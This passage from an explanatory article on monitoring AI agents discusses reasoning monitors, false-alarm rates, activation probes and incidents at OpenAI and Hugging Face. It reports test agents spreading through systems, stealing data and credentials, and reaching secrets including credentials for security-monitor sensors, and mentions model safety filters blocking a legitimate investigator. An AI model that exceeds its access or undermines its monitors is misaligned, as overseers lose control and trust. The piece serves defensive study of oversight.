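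OpenAI says that the reasoning monitors it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident. The monitors' usefulness also depends on how many false alarms they raise on other work. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and the monitors wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, staff would get 20 false alarms. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. In June, the test continued despite the uncertainty.

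Hugging Face's experience is more favourable to anomaly detection. Its pipeline exposed an unfamiliar attacker that took more than 17,000 recorded actions. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes a post in which Hugging Face explains that it had to connect thousands of weak signals, because thousands of failed attempts hid the successful ones. But the pipeline didn't prevent the theft of data and credentials. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day. Part of the delay may therefore have been in responding to alerts.

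### Advantages for AI defenders

An AI company can usually read prompts, answers and agents' actions in clear text, while network defenders often see only encrypted packets. Anthropic's exchange classifier uses this access to judge prompts and answers together. Attackers can disguise a request with code words and scattered fragments, but the protected model still has to understand it, so another model has some chance of understanding it too. The lower scores on science questions suggest that heavy disguises make the answers less useful.

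Language models can also judge what a text means, which narrows the semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described. Hugging Face used one to sort its alarms and others to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. But METR found that its own AI analysts made errors a careful person would have avoided. They often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and one failed to make clear that a disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR also used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, mainly to study some 1,300 very long transcripts and the message board. A monitor that read each transcript once would cost much less but would probably miss more.

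A third advantage is that AI companies own the system they protect. They can measure the model's activations, limit an agent's tools, or shut down a test, whereas a network defender protects software from many suppliers. This access is why Anthropic's probe needs little compute. But companies that rent a model usually can't see its activations, and the owner has to fit a new probe when the model changes. Ownership also doesn't guarantee quick detection. In the July incident, OpenAI controlled the models, the test and the servers, and still took weeks to recognize what was happening. Owners also have to keep agents away from the monitors. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents eventually gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool.

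A false alarm from an AI detector may lead only to a second check. Out of a million exchanges, Anthropic's probe would send about 55,000 to a larger model, and the system would refuse about 500. People would need more than 9,000 hours to review the 55,000 at ten minutes each. The larger model checks them automatically, and most users never know that a check took place.

The remaining false alarms can still cause serious problems for particular users. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The filters had correctly detected the commands but couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. While responding to the break-in, Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.
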